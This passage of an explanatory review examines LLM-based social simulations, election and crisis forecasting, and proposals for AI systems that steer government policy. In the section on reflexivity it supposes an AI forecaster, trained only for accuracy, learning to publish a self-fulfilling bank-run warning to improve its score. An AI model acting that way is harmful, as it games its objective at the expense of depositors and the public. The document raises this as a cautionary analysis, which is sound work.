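The Claude agents were much worse at predicting behaviour than opinions. Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they could share, cooperate or keep the money. None of the agents predicted their choices better than a forecast that everyone would make the average choice. Riots and bank runs depend on what people do, so this failure is more relevant to crises than the success with opinions.

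The agents' answers also vary too little. The standard deviation of their answers was 70% of the human figure when the agents were given demographic profiles, and 87% when they were given interviews and surveys. Suppose anger at a government follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and people protest when their anger exceeds 90. About 2.3% of the population would protest. If the standard deviation were 70% as large, only 0.2% would, and at 87% it would be 1.1%. A simulation could therefore get the average right and still miss most of the people who would protest.

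Newer models do not necessarily reduce this narrowing. Park and colleagues found little of it in GPT-4o, an older model, when they gave the model demographic profiles.

### Leakage and the prediction of experiments

Language models can also predict how people will respond to an experiment. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play representative samples of Americans who had read different messages. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85. The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature*, according to the economist Steve Bickley. It covers 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people.

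The text used to train a language model may include the results of the experiments, a problem known as leakage. A model trained on accounts of an event may simply reproduce the outcome, so only events after its training data end provide a fair test. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted by that date. The correlations stayed high, which is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just repeating results from its training data.

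Predictions can correlate strongly with the true effects and still have large errors. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 exaggerated the effects, and the best Claude agents overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9 in Park and colleagues' five experiments. A simulated public with the same fault would overreact to bad news and produce false alarms.

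The models are also weaker on some of the subjects that matter most for unrest. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) correctly predicted 78% of the results of 276 experiments in everyday settings, but did worse on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so leakage may have raised the 78%. Training on human responses should help. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its best model's predictions for new studies came 36% closer to the real responses.

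Researchers have tried several ways to avoid leakage when using past events. The simplest is to tell the model to pretend not to know the outcome, but *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research showing that this does not work reliably. WarAgent, a simulation of historical conflicts between countries, hides the countries' names. That probably helps, but a model may well recognise the First World War from the pattern of alliances. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) takes a more informative approach, simulating the 2021 Czech election from voters' profiles and also asking the models directly about the result to measure what they already knew. The simulation was about as accurate as late polls, but only accuracy beyond what the models already knew should count in its favour.

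Leakage can also affect theories. In an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues, pairs of language-model agents tried to choose the same name for something, then moved to new partners, and the population eventually settled on one name. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models' training data had included such games and how they should end. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that nothing in the literature specifies which name should win. When asked, every model described the game as one against a single opponent, not a population. A small committed minority could also overturn an established name, which should not happen if the agents were reproducing a fixed outcome.

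The reply is convincing for this game, which the researchers chose partly because it has no correct answer. They acknowledge that leakage may spoil other games. When they asked about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject it, most models generated answers attributing their choices to published research. Even if a convention truly emerges among language models, researchers would need a separate test to learn whether people would behave the same way.

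### Elections

Elections are the closest thing to a regular public test of these simulations. *GA-S³* (2025) describes a simulation of the 2024 American presidential election, made before the result was known, with voters based on survey and census data. It predicted that Kamala Harris would win eight of 15 battleground states and Donald Trump the other seven. Trump won the election and all seven of the main swing states.

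*General Decision Models* (2026) gives detailed results for a similar program, ElectionSim, which simulated more than 330,000 voters with GPT-4o-mini. It predicted the 2024 winner correctly in 46 of 51 states, counting Washington, D.C. as a state. Six states changed sides between 2020 and 2024, so simply repeating the 2020 results would have been right in 45. ElectionSim's estimates of each party's vote share were off by about three points on average and leaned towards Harris. Another model in the same comparison was right in 47 states even though its average error was more than twice as large, so counting correct states is a poor way to rank these simulations.

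*FlockVote* (2025) did even better, getting every state right except Nevada, which it gave to the Democrats by 0.17%. But it came out more than a year after the vote. Even if the result wasn't in the language model's training data, the researchers knew it and could have adjusted the profiles and questions until the simulation matched it.

Modelers can adjust many parts of these simulations, including how much detail they give each voter. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) had a language model fill in more and more details about each simulated voter. This made the voters seem more lifelike but worsened the forecast, as the electorate moved steadily to the left until every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though those results were presumably in the training data.

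Success in one kind of election may not carry over to another. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) wrongly predicted both South Korean general elections it tested. The researchers suspect that the agents needed information about real local candidates instead of a generic candidate for each party, and built a version with all 244 districts to try this. The explanation is sensible, but they proposed it after the failure, so it needs testing on a new election.

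The 2026 midterms provided a cleaner test because the models could not have read about the outcome. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated respondents with the right benchmark, polling averages from the same day, in 14 Senate races. The typical error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points for the simulated respondents and 6.4 for the polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races on one day are a small sample. Simulations might still be useful if they are cheaper than polls, but they have not been shown to capture anything about voters that polls miss.

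### Weak validation and fragile results

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen had only subjective validation, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. None included the checks needed to show which assumptions drove the results, and most relied on a single run. Since the same prompt can produce different answers, one run is weak evidence of how a simulation usually turns out.

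The reviewers also argue that researchers often test the wrong thing. Researchers may validate a simulation of how a social network's algorithm affects polarisation by checking how closely its posts resemble real ones, when they should be checking who reacts to whom. In the journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) note some progress, since about half the studies made at least some comparison with outside data.

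A small simulation costs too little to justify skipping repeated runs. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of 100 agents who each have ten interactions in each of 100 rounds. At OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025, this would cost about $5 a run. Cost does matter for the largest simulations. With 8.8 million agents, as in the rule-based model of Austria, the same activity per agent would cost about $440,000 a run.

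*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows why the checks are necessary. The researchers had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every agent's profile described it as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff. The researchers changed only the profile's layout, writing it as a paragraph, a list or a table. With GPT-5.2, this changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. They ran each version 30 times, so chance cannot explain the gap. With another model, the same change made a one-point difference.

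A modeller who happened to use a table could thus publish a finding about human cooperation that would disappear if they had used a paragraph instead. The difference between the two models makes the problem worse, because researchers can learn little about one model by checking another. Ye and colleagues would keep the method, but they want researchers to vary such choices and claim only what holds across them, with the strictest checks for claims about policy.

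*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that groups of agents can cooperate about as much as groups of people, although the individual agents do not behave like individual people. Such a simulation might match past data and still fail when circumstances change, because its agents produce the group result by behaving differently from people.

Defenders of the approach accept many of these faults but think researchers can reduce them. According to Stanford (2025), the researcher Jacy Anthis acknowledged that the models give biased answers that vary too little and that they generalise poorly to new settings, but expected another year of work to improve them substantially. Park and colleagues' revised results partly support this. Interviews and surveys closed about half the gap between simulated and human answers on most of their measures of distortion,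 and training on other people's responses closed more. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) addresses the complaint about validation by comparing agents' comments with those the real users wrote.

Another reply is to limit what the simulations are used for. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable as replacements for people and studies how to combine their answers with human data. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* argues that a model can predict well and still fail validation tests, because it can predict an outcome without reproducing the process behind it. This seems right, and it partly helps the forecasters, since a crisis warning needs only to be accurate. But they have to demonstrate that accuracy with a record of forecasts, because it cannot be inferred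 from how realistic the agents seem.

### Unrest and other collective events

None of the simulations described here made a dated forecast of a society-wide crisis, so there is no forecast to score as right or wrong. Someone may have published one without attracting much notice, but neither side cites one as evidence.

Researchers have used language models to simulate crises. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) was an early attempt, and it warns that agents may replay real events from their training data and become more and more alike in long runs. WarAgent's developers compared its alliances and declarations of war with the historical record. These simulations are retrodictions at best, and they are weaker evidence than retrodictions from an ordinary equation because the language model may already have learned the outcome from its training data.

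The errors found in smaller tests would push a forecast of unrest in opposite directions. Too little variety among the agents removes the angriest people, which should make revolts too rare. But in a simulation of Reddit that Larooij and Törnberg review, agents followed the crowd more than people do, which should make revolts spread too easily. Nobody knows which error would be larger, so a forecaster could not simply correct for a known bias.

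Li and colleagues came closest to testing language models on a major crisis without leakage from the training data. They chose the 2026 war in the Middle East because it began after the models' training data ended. At 11 points in the first days of the conflict, they gave the models only the news available at the time and asked 42 questions that later events would settle. The models reasoned better about economic and logistical matters than about political signals between several governments. However, each model read the news and answered on its own, as in the AI forecasting contests, so the study did not test a simulated population. The researchers also say they did not intend it as a forecasting benchmark.

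Some developers promise much more. MiroFish, a popular open-source program, builds a population of agents from breaking news, draft policies or financial signals, and its developers advertise it as an engine for "Predicting Anything". A user could ask it when a government will fall and get a detailed story from thousands of agents, but the detail would not make the date more reliable. The developers could test the program by sealing a few hundred forecasts, as Sornette's group did with bubbles, and comparing their accuracy with that of a single language model that reads the same news. If the single model did as well, simulating a society would not have improved the forecasts.

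Crises are too rare for researchers to test each new language model properly. The Task Force model's ten-year test included 21 outbreaks of instability worldwide, or about two a year. If developers replace a language model after a year, researchers can test it on only about two new outbreaks, and its successor's training data may include reports of both. Researchers could keep one model running for a decade, or train one only on text written before 1990 and test it on the years that followed. The second option would be much faster, but the researchers would still know what happened in those years, so they would have to finalize the agents' profiles and prompts before seeing any results.

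## What steering a society requires beyond forecasting it

Forecasting a crisis only requires knowing that it is likely, but preventing one also requires knowing which action would make it less likely and taking that action in time. Since 2010, several groups have proposed computer systems that would help governments do this for whole societies. The most ambitious group never got the money to build its simulator, and most of the others have produced only simulated results. Existing models can help a government compare responses to a shock that has already hit, but there is no good evidence yet that one could keep a country stable.

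### From the Living Earth Simulator to AI planners

The physicist Dirk Helbing, of ETH Zurich, came up with the idea for FuturICT around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, because he thought governments had too few advisers who understood complex systems. It entered a European Commission competition that offered each winner up to €1 billion over ten years. The FuturICT Consortium's *FuturICT Flagship Proposal* (2012) describes a "Planetary Nervous System" that would gather data from phones, sensors, social media and public infrastructure. A "Living Earth Simulator" would feed the data into models of society, the economy, technology and the environment, so that users could ask "what if" questions. A public platform would give citizens as well as officials access to both systems.

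Gisler and Sornette (2021), in *Testing the Social Bubble Hypothesis*, quote a 2010 press release in which the organisers offered "credible and actionable forecasts", and notes from a 2011 meeting that describe "building an information system that saves the world before the catastrophe is here". The organisers' proposal was more careful, and mostly promised short-term scenarios, warnings of side effects and tests of assumptions.

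Sornette, who developed the crash forecasts based on accelerating prices, led one of FuturICT's focus areas, and Gisler attended its meetings as an ethnographer. They interviewed 31 people, nearly all of them involved in the project. More than 60% said it would not deliver what it promised, a high share for people who hoped to benefit from the funding. None of these doubters belonged to the consortium that ran the project, and half of them considered such shortfalls normal in research.

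On 28 January 2013 the Commission chose two other projects, one on graphene and one on modelling the human brain, according to CORDIS's *Flagships of Science*. A successor to FuturICT began in 2017 with about €2.6 million, less than 0.3% of the original sum. FLAG-ERA's *FuturICT 2.0* (2016) lists more modest aims, such as new financial incentives for recycling and sharing. Because the original simulator lost the funding competition, there are no forecasts to check, but the loss doesn't show that the simulator would have failed.

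In *A History of Possible Futures*, Turchin, Witoszek and colleagues (2018) proposed a system aimed more directly at crises. They call it multipath forecasting and compare it to weather forecasts that combine many runs of a model. It would give a probability for each path a country might take, from quick recovery to collapse. They planned to study eight countries in depth, collect data on 200 societies that had faced crises in the past five centuries, and use both to build simulations that would include people's values and sense of justice as well as wages and debts. Their stated aim was to explore scenarios, not to make "hard" predictions.

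The researchers planned to repeatedly run the model on past crises and correct its errors until the likely paths matched history. Those crises could not then test the model, because the researchers would have used them to build it. They also planned a cleaner test on four cases from outside Europe, but four is very few for a model with dozens of factors.

The team has since built parts of the system. Turchin's *Multipath Forecasting* (2021) presents a prototype fitted to American history in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and uses it to explore how different policies might affect unrest after 2020. The team also compiled a database of 168 past crises. In 2025 it published a plan to project Japan's political stress up to 2050 under several policies, and to check the results after ten years. This would be a proper dated forecast, but Japan will follow only one path, so the forecasts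 for the other policies will remain untested.

AI researchers have also let a program choose the policy. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce simulated a handful of workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. A program called the planner sets their income taxes. The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error, each adjusting to the other. The researchers scored each policy by multiplying equality by total output, and the planner's taxes scored 16% higher than taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. When people played a version of the game online, the two tax policies achieved a similar balance of equality and output, so the 16% advantage seems to have depended on the simulated workers.

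More recent proposals use language models. *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, simulates up to 100 language-model agents, with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data, and has another language model set their taxes. Its taxes also beat Saez's formula, again in simulation. Governments have begun to make proposals too. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for an AI system that would track how laws affect the population and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%, but a faster system will not necessarily predict a law's effects better.

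### What a thermostat has and a government lacks

A thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature because it has a thermometer, heating with a known effect, enough power for cold weather, and a target that someone has chosen. A system for steering a society would need an equivalent of each.

Existing tools measure some parts of society fairly well: recession-detection rules for downturns, DebtRank for losses between banks, and VIEWS for deaths in armed conflict. Political stress is much harder to measure. Because Turchin's Political Stress Indicator has no threshold that marks a crisis, a government could see the reading double without knowing whether it needed to act.

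Predicting a policy's effects is harder still, and a model can forecast well without being able to do it. The Political Instability Task Force ranks countries' risk of instability partly by infant mortality, which is probably a good stand-in for poverty and weak government. But a vaccination campaign that halved infant mortality would not necessarily halve the risk of civil war. Models that represent a mechanism, such as the British lockdown model and bank stress tests, are better for judging policies because they can trace how the effects of a closure or a loss would spread.

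Language-model agents can react to any proposed policy, but even the best exaggerated effects about fivefold. A government that used them to plan a campaign to shift opinion by ten points might shift it by only two.

A policy can also work too slowly to prevent a crisis, as structural-demographic theory's equations show. Suppose a country's relative wage has fallen to 0.8, half its population works, and its elite has grown to 2% of the population. With the constants from Turchin's model of America before the Civil War, raising the relative wage to 1.1 lowers the Political Stress Indicator by only 3% at first, because higher wages leave less income for the elite to divide, which raises the formula's measure of competition within the elite. The elite then shrinks by about 0.018% of the population a year, so it takes 55 years to return to 1%. A government that expected a crisis within ten years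 would need something faster. Central banks can lend to a struggling bank overnight, which is one reason financial crises look easier to contain than political ones.

Steering a society requires a goal, and none of the models supplies one. Zheng and colleagues scored societies by multiplying equality by output, but this is only one of many reasonable choices. A society with an equality score of 0.8 and an output of 100 would get 80 points, while one with an equality score of 0.6 and an output of 140 would get 84. Many people would still prefer the first, and data could not prove them wrong.

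Stability is a questionable aim. In the 1920s the United States restricted immigration, and several leading universities tightened admissions, largely on class and ethnic grounds. According to structural-demographic theory, both measures reduced pressure towards unrest, the first by supporting wages and the second by limiting the number of people competing for elite positions. A system designed only to minimise political stress might therefore have recommended them.

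### When a forecast changes the outcome

Reflexivity is the effect that a forecast, or action taken in response to it, has on the event being forecast. One of the people Gisler and Sornette interviewed thought reflexivity would cause FuturICT to fail, arguing that if an observatory could predict crises, people would anticipate its predictions and behave differently.

The economist Robert Lucas made the classic argument that a policy can change the behavior its forecasts rely on in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by half a point for every point that inflation exceeds them. People have expected 2% inflation for decades. A model fitted to those decades would predict that raising inflation to 6% will cut unemployment to 3%, and at first it would be right. But once people expect 6%, they set wages and prices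 accordingly, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation remains at 6%. The prediction fails because the model relied on steady expectations, which the policy changed.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Researchers usually assume that a model's predictions do not affect the data it will face. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model, and define its expected error as

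PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases after people respond to that model, and ℓ is the model's error on a single case z. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to such a model if people's responses are weak enough and the error function is suitably smooth and curved. If the responses are too strong, retraining may never converge.

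In a hypothetical country, the risk of a crisis is 60% if nobody warns of one, but published warnings prompt reforms that reduce the risk. After each period, the modeller revises the forecast to match the risk just observed.

| Period | Mild response: forecast | Mild response: actual risk | Strong response: forecast | Strong response: actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
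| 2 | 30% | 45% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 41.3% | 0% | 60% |

With the mild response, each point of forecast risk lowers the actual risk by half a point, and the forecast and the actual risk converge on 40%. With the strong response, each point lowers it by a full point, and the forecast is wrong every time, as alarm leads to reform, reform to calm data, and calm data to complacency. In the mild case, a forecast of 60% would be more useful than the stable forecast of 40%. It would be inaccurate, but it would reduce the risk to 30%, at least until people noticed the exaggeration.

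Successful warnings also make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 countries a 40% risk of a crisis, and half of them respond with reforms that cut their risk to 10%. On average, there will then be 25 crises instead of 40. Anyone who scores the model without considering the reforms will count 75 false alarms instead of 60 and conclude that it overstates the risk. If the modeller then lowers the forecast to 25% and governments stop reforming, the average will return to 40 crises.

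A warning about a bank run can cause the run it predicts. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Queues formed outside its branches the next day. The bank already had serious funding problems, but the news caused the run.

A forecaster can get a better score by causing a bank run. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if depositors stay calm, and a 99% chance if a public warning frightens them. Publishing either number would be accurate, because a forecast of 99% would itself be the warning. But the 99% forecast has a better expected Brier score (0.0099 versus 0.0196, where lower is better). An AI system trained only to forecast accurately, and able to influence depositors, could therefore learn to publish the warning even though it would probably cause the bank to fail.

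A warning that helps avert a crisis can look like an error, and the remedies for this are partial. Regulators can warn a bank privately and publish the warning years later so that outsiders can check their record. Forecasters can also give separate probabilities for a country with and without a particular reform. This keeps averted crises from counting as errors, but only one of the two forecasts can be checked. Comparing countries that reformed with countries that did not may also mislead, because governments that respond to warnings may be better run than those that ignore them. Sealed forecasts like those of Sornette's group avoid the problem because nobody can read them until afterwards, but this also means they cannot help prevent a crisis.

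### Crises that reform may have defused

Warnings are useful only if reform works. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four societies that faced growing pressure and unrest but avoided the worst outcomes: Rome from 494 to 287 BCE, England from 1819 to 1838, Russia in the mid-nineteenth century, and the United States from 1914 to 1939. The cases come from the team's crisis database, which scores severity by counting how many of 15 possible consequences occurred.

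In each case, people in power made concessions. Rome abolished debt bondage and gave ordinary citizens their own officials, Russia freed its serfs, and the United States introduced an income tax and protected trade unions. Hoyer and colleagues argue that such reforms work best early, while the state still has money and elites are still fairly united. But this is also when elites profit most from leaving things as they are.

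The four cases cannot show that reform caused their mild outcomes, because the researchers selected them for those outcomes. Four successes would be impressive out of five attempts at major reform, but not out of fifty. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that rulers in the worse crises mostly resisted reform, but they leave the detailed comparison to future work. In two well-known counterexamples, Louis XVI's ministers tried to reform French taxes before the revolution of 1789, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms preceded the collapse of the Soviet Union.

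Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that the four societies had other advantages. All had expanded by conquest, which gave them resources to spend on reform. Rome and England sent many people abroad, and foreign enemies gave elites a reason to keep the population on their side. The four societies may also have been under less pressure than those that broke down. Hoyer and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't calculate the Political Stress Indicator for the four, and some of their evidence suggests it. Rome shows little sign of fiscal distress, American public debt was low before the First World War, and Russia's nobility was still fairly united.

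Hoyer and colleagues end England's crisis in 1838, but Chartism became a mass movement that year, when reformers published the People's Charter, which demanded the vote for all men. Parliament rejected the movement's petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and did not give all men the vote until 1918. Earlier labour laws and a wider franchise may well have helped, but England got through its most dangerous decade without granting the protesters' main demand.

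Russia is an even weaker example, and Hoyer and colleagues say its crisis was arguably only delayed. In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen (2015) compared peasant groups before and after the emancipation of 1861. Unrest among former serfs rose sharply after the reform, apparently because its terms disappointed them and local nobles controlled its implementation. A model that predicted calm because the reform had been announced would have been wrong, at least in the short run.

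The American case is the most convincing of the four. Relative wages began to rise and elite wealth began to fall early in the twentieth century, before the United States entered the First World War, so the war cannot be the whole explanation. Later laws reinforced the early reforms. But the war, the Depression, immigration limits and new labour laws all came within about 25 years, and one country's history is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

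Researchers can learn more about a policy's effects when it reaches some places but not others. Thiemo Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, used the gradual introduction of India's rural job guarantee and found that bad monsoons led to less violence after the programme arrived than before. But Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston (2014), in *Aid Under Fire*, compared Philippine towns just poor enough to qualify for a development programme with towns just above the limit, and found that the programme increased deaths. They suggest that insurgents attacked to stop it from winning people over. Both policies sound sensible, so a planner would have needed this kind of evidence to know which one would reduce violence.

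### The case for trying

Supporters of AI steering can reasonably reply that governments already steer. Finance ministers and central banks regularly act on poor forecasts, so we should compare officials who use AI with officials who don't, rather than AI with perfection. Better data could also help. Much of the information that models lack, such as loans between banks or how evenly split groups settle an argument, can be collected.

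AI is also improving quickly, and since the spring of 2025 the best bots have caught up with professional forecasters. A doubt that was reasonable when FuturICT lost its bid in 2013 may soon be unreasonable. However, planners cannot learn what each policy causes from better forecasts alone. AI systems would probably also need to help design and analyse experiments, which they may well become good at.

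Warnings can be worth acting on even when most are false alarms. In its ten-year test, the Task Force model gave 251 warnings, of which 18 were correct. Suppose that sending mediators and aid costs 1 unit per warning, prevents one in five outbreaks, and saves 100 units for each outbreak prevented. Acting on every warning would cost 251 units and save 360. Sending the same help in all 1,246 cases tested, each a country in a given year, would cost 1,246 units and save only 420, so the model would make an otherwise wasteful policy worthwhile.

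### The case against

That calculation assumes that help does no harm. If help set off an outbreak in just 2% of the 233 countries that would otherwise have stayed calm, it would cause nearly five outbreaks and prevent fewer than four. A person who gives one government bad advice does limited damage, but an AI system advising dozens could repeat the same mistake in all of them at once. Central control would also remove the variation between places that lets researchers notice mistakes.

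People also learn to game whatever the system measures. In *The AI Economist*, simulated workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their taxes. The planner could keep adjusting to this because it could rerun its small simulated economy as often as necessary, which no country can do with its own.

Governments can also manipulate a measure. From 2007, Argentina's government interfered with its statistics agency, and official inflation fell far below independent estimates. The Political Stress Indicator would be easy to manipulate because the number of government posts appears in the denominator. A government could halve the indicator by doubling the number of posts, even if no one ambitious wanted the new jobs. It could also reduce measured distrust by making people afraid to tell pollsters the truth.

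The most serious objection to such a system is that it gives power to whoever sets its aim, who decides whose discontent counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. Hoyer and colleagues list the violent suppression of dissent among the ways past societies contained unrest, and a system that could detect a protest movement early would be as useful to a dictator as to a reformer. They also point out that modest reforms may preserve unjust institutions that a more disruptive crisis would have removed.

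FuturICT's organisers were aware of this danger. They promised democratic control and privacy protection, and the summary of FuturICT 2.0 warns that misuse of data and AI could bring "creeping authoritarianism". Helbing later became a prominent critic of digital control, in *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) and elsewhere. But democratic control depends on the institutions that enforce it, and governments are most tempted to override those institutions during a severe crisis.

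### What governments could use now

The best-supported use of these models is to compare responses to a known shock. Once a pandemic, bank failure or loss of gas supplies has happened, nobody needs to predict it, and researchers can use a model of supply chains or loans to find which response would do the least damage. The evidence is still thin, since the British lockdown forecast was a single success, but the method relies on links between firms that researchers can measure.

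Governments could also use recession-detection rules to start emergency payments automatically. A false alarm would cost some money but do little other harm, and if the payments shortened the recession, that would be a further benefit. Rankings of countries by risk can justify similarly cheap and reversible steps, such as storing food aid nearby. Simulated populations may help officials find overlooked objections to a draft policy, as long as the officials then ask real people.

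The evidence does not support changing taxes to lower a national stress index, restricting protests because a model predicts unrest, or letting an AI system adjust policy without human approval. Each requires causal knowledge that none of the models has been shown to provide, and mistakes would be hard to reverse.

Developers of AI planners could start by showing on a small scale that their systems can predict a policy's effects. When a government introduces a policy district by district, in random order, the developers could publish the effect they expect in each district beforehand. Officials could then compare both these predictions and local experts' guesses with the results. Beating the experts on dozens of ordinary policies, such as school meals or bus fares, would justify trying the planner on something more important.
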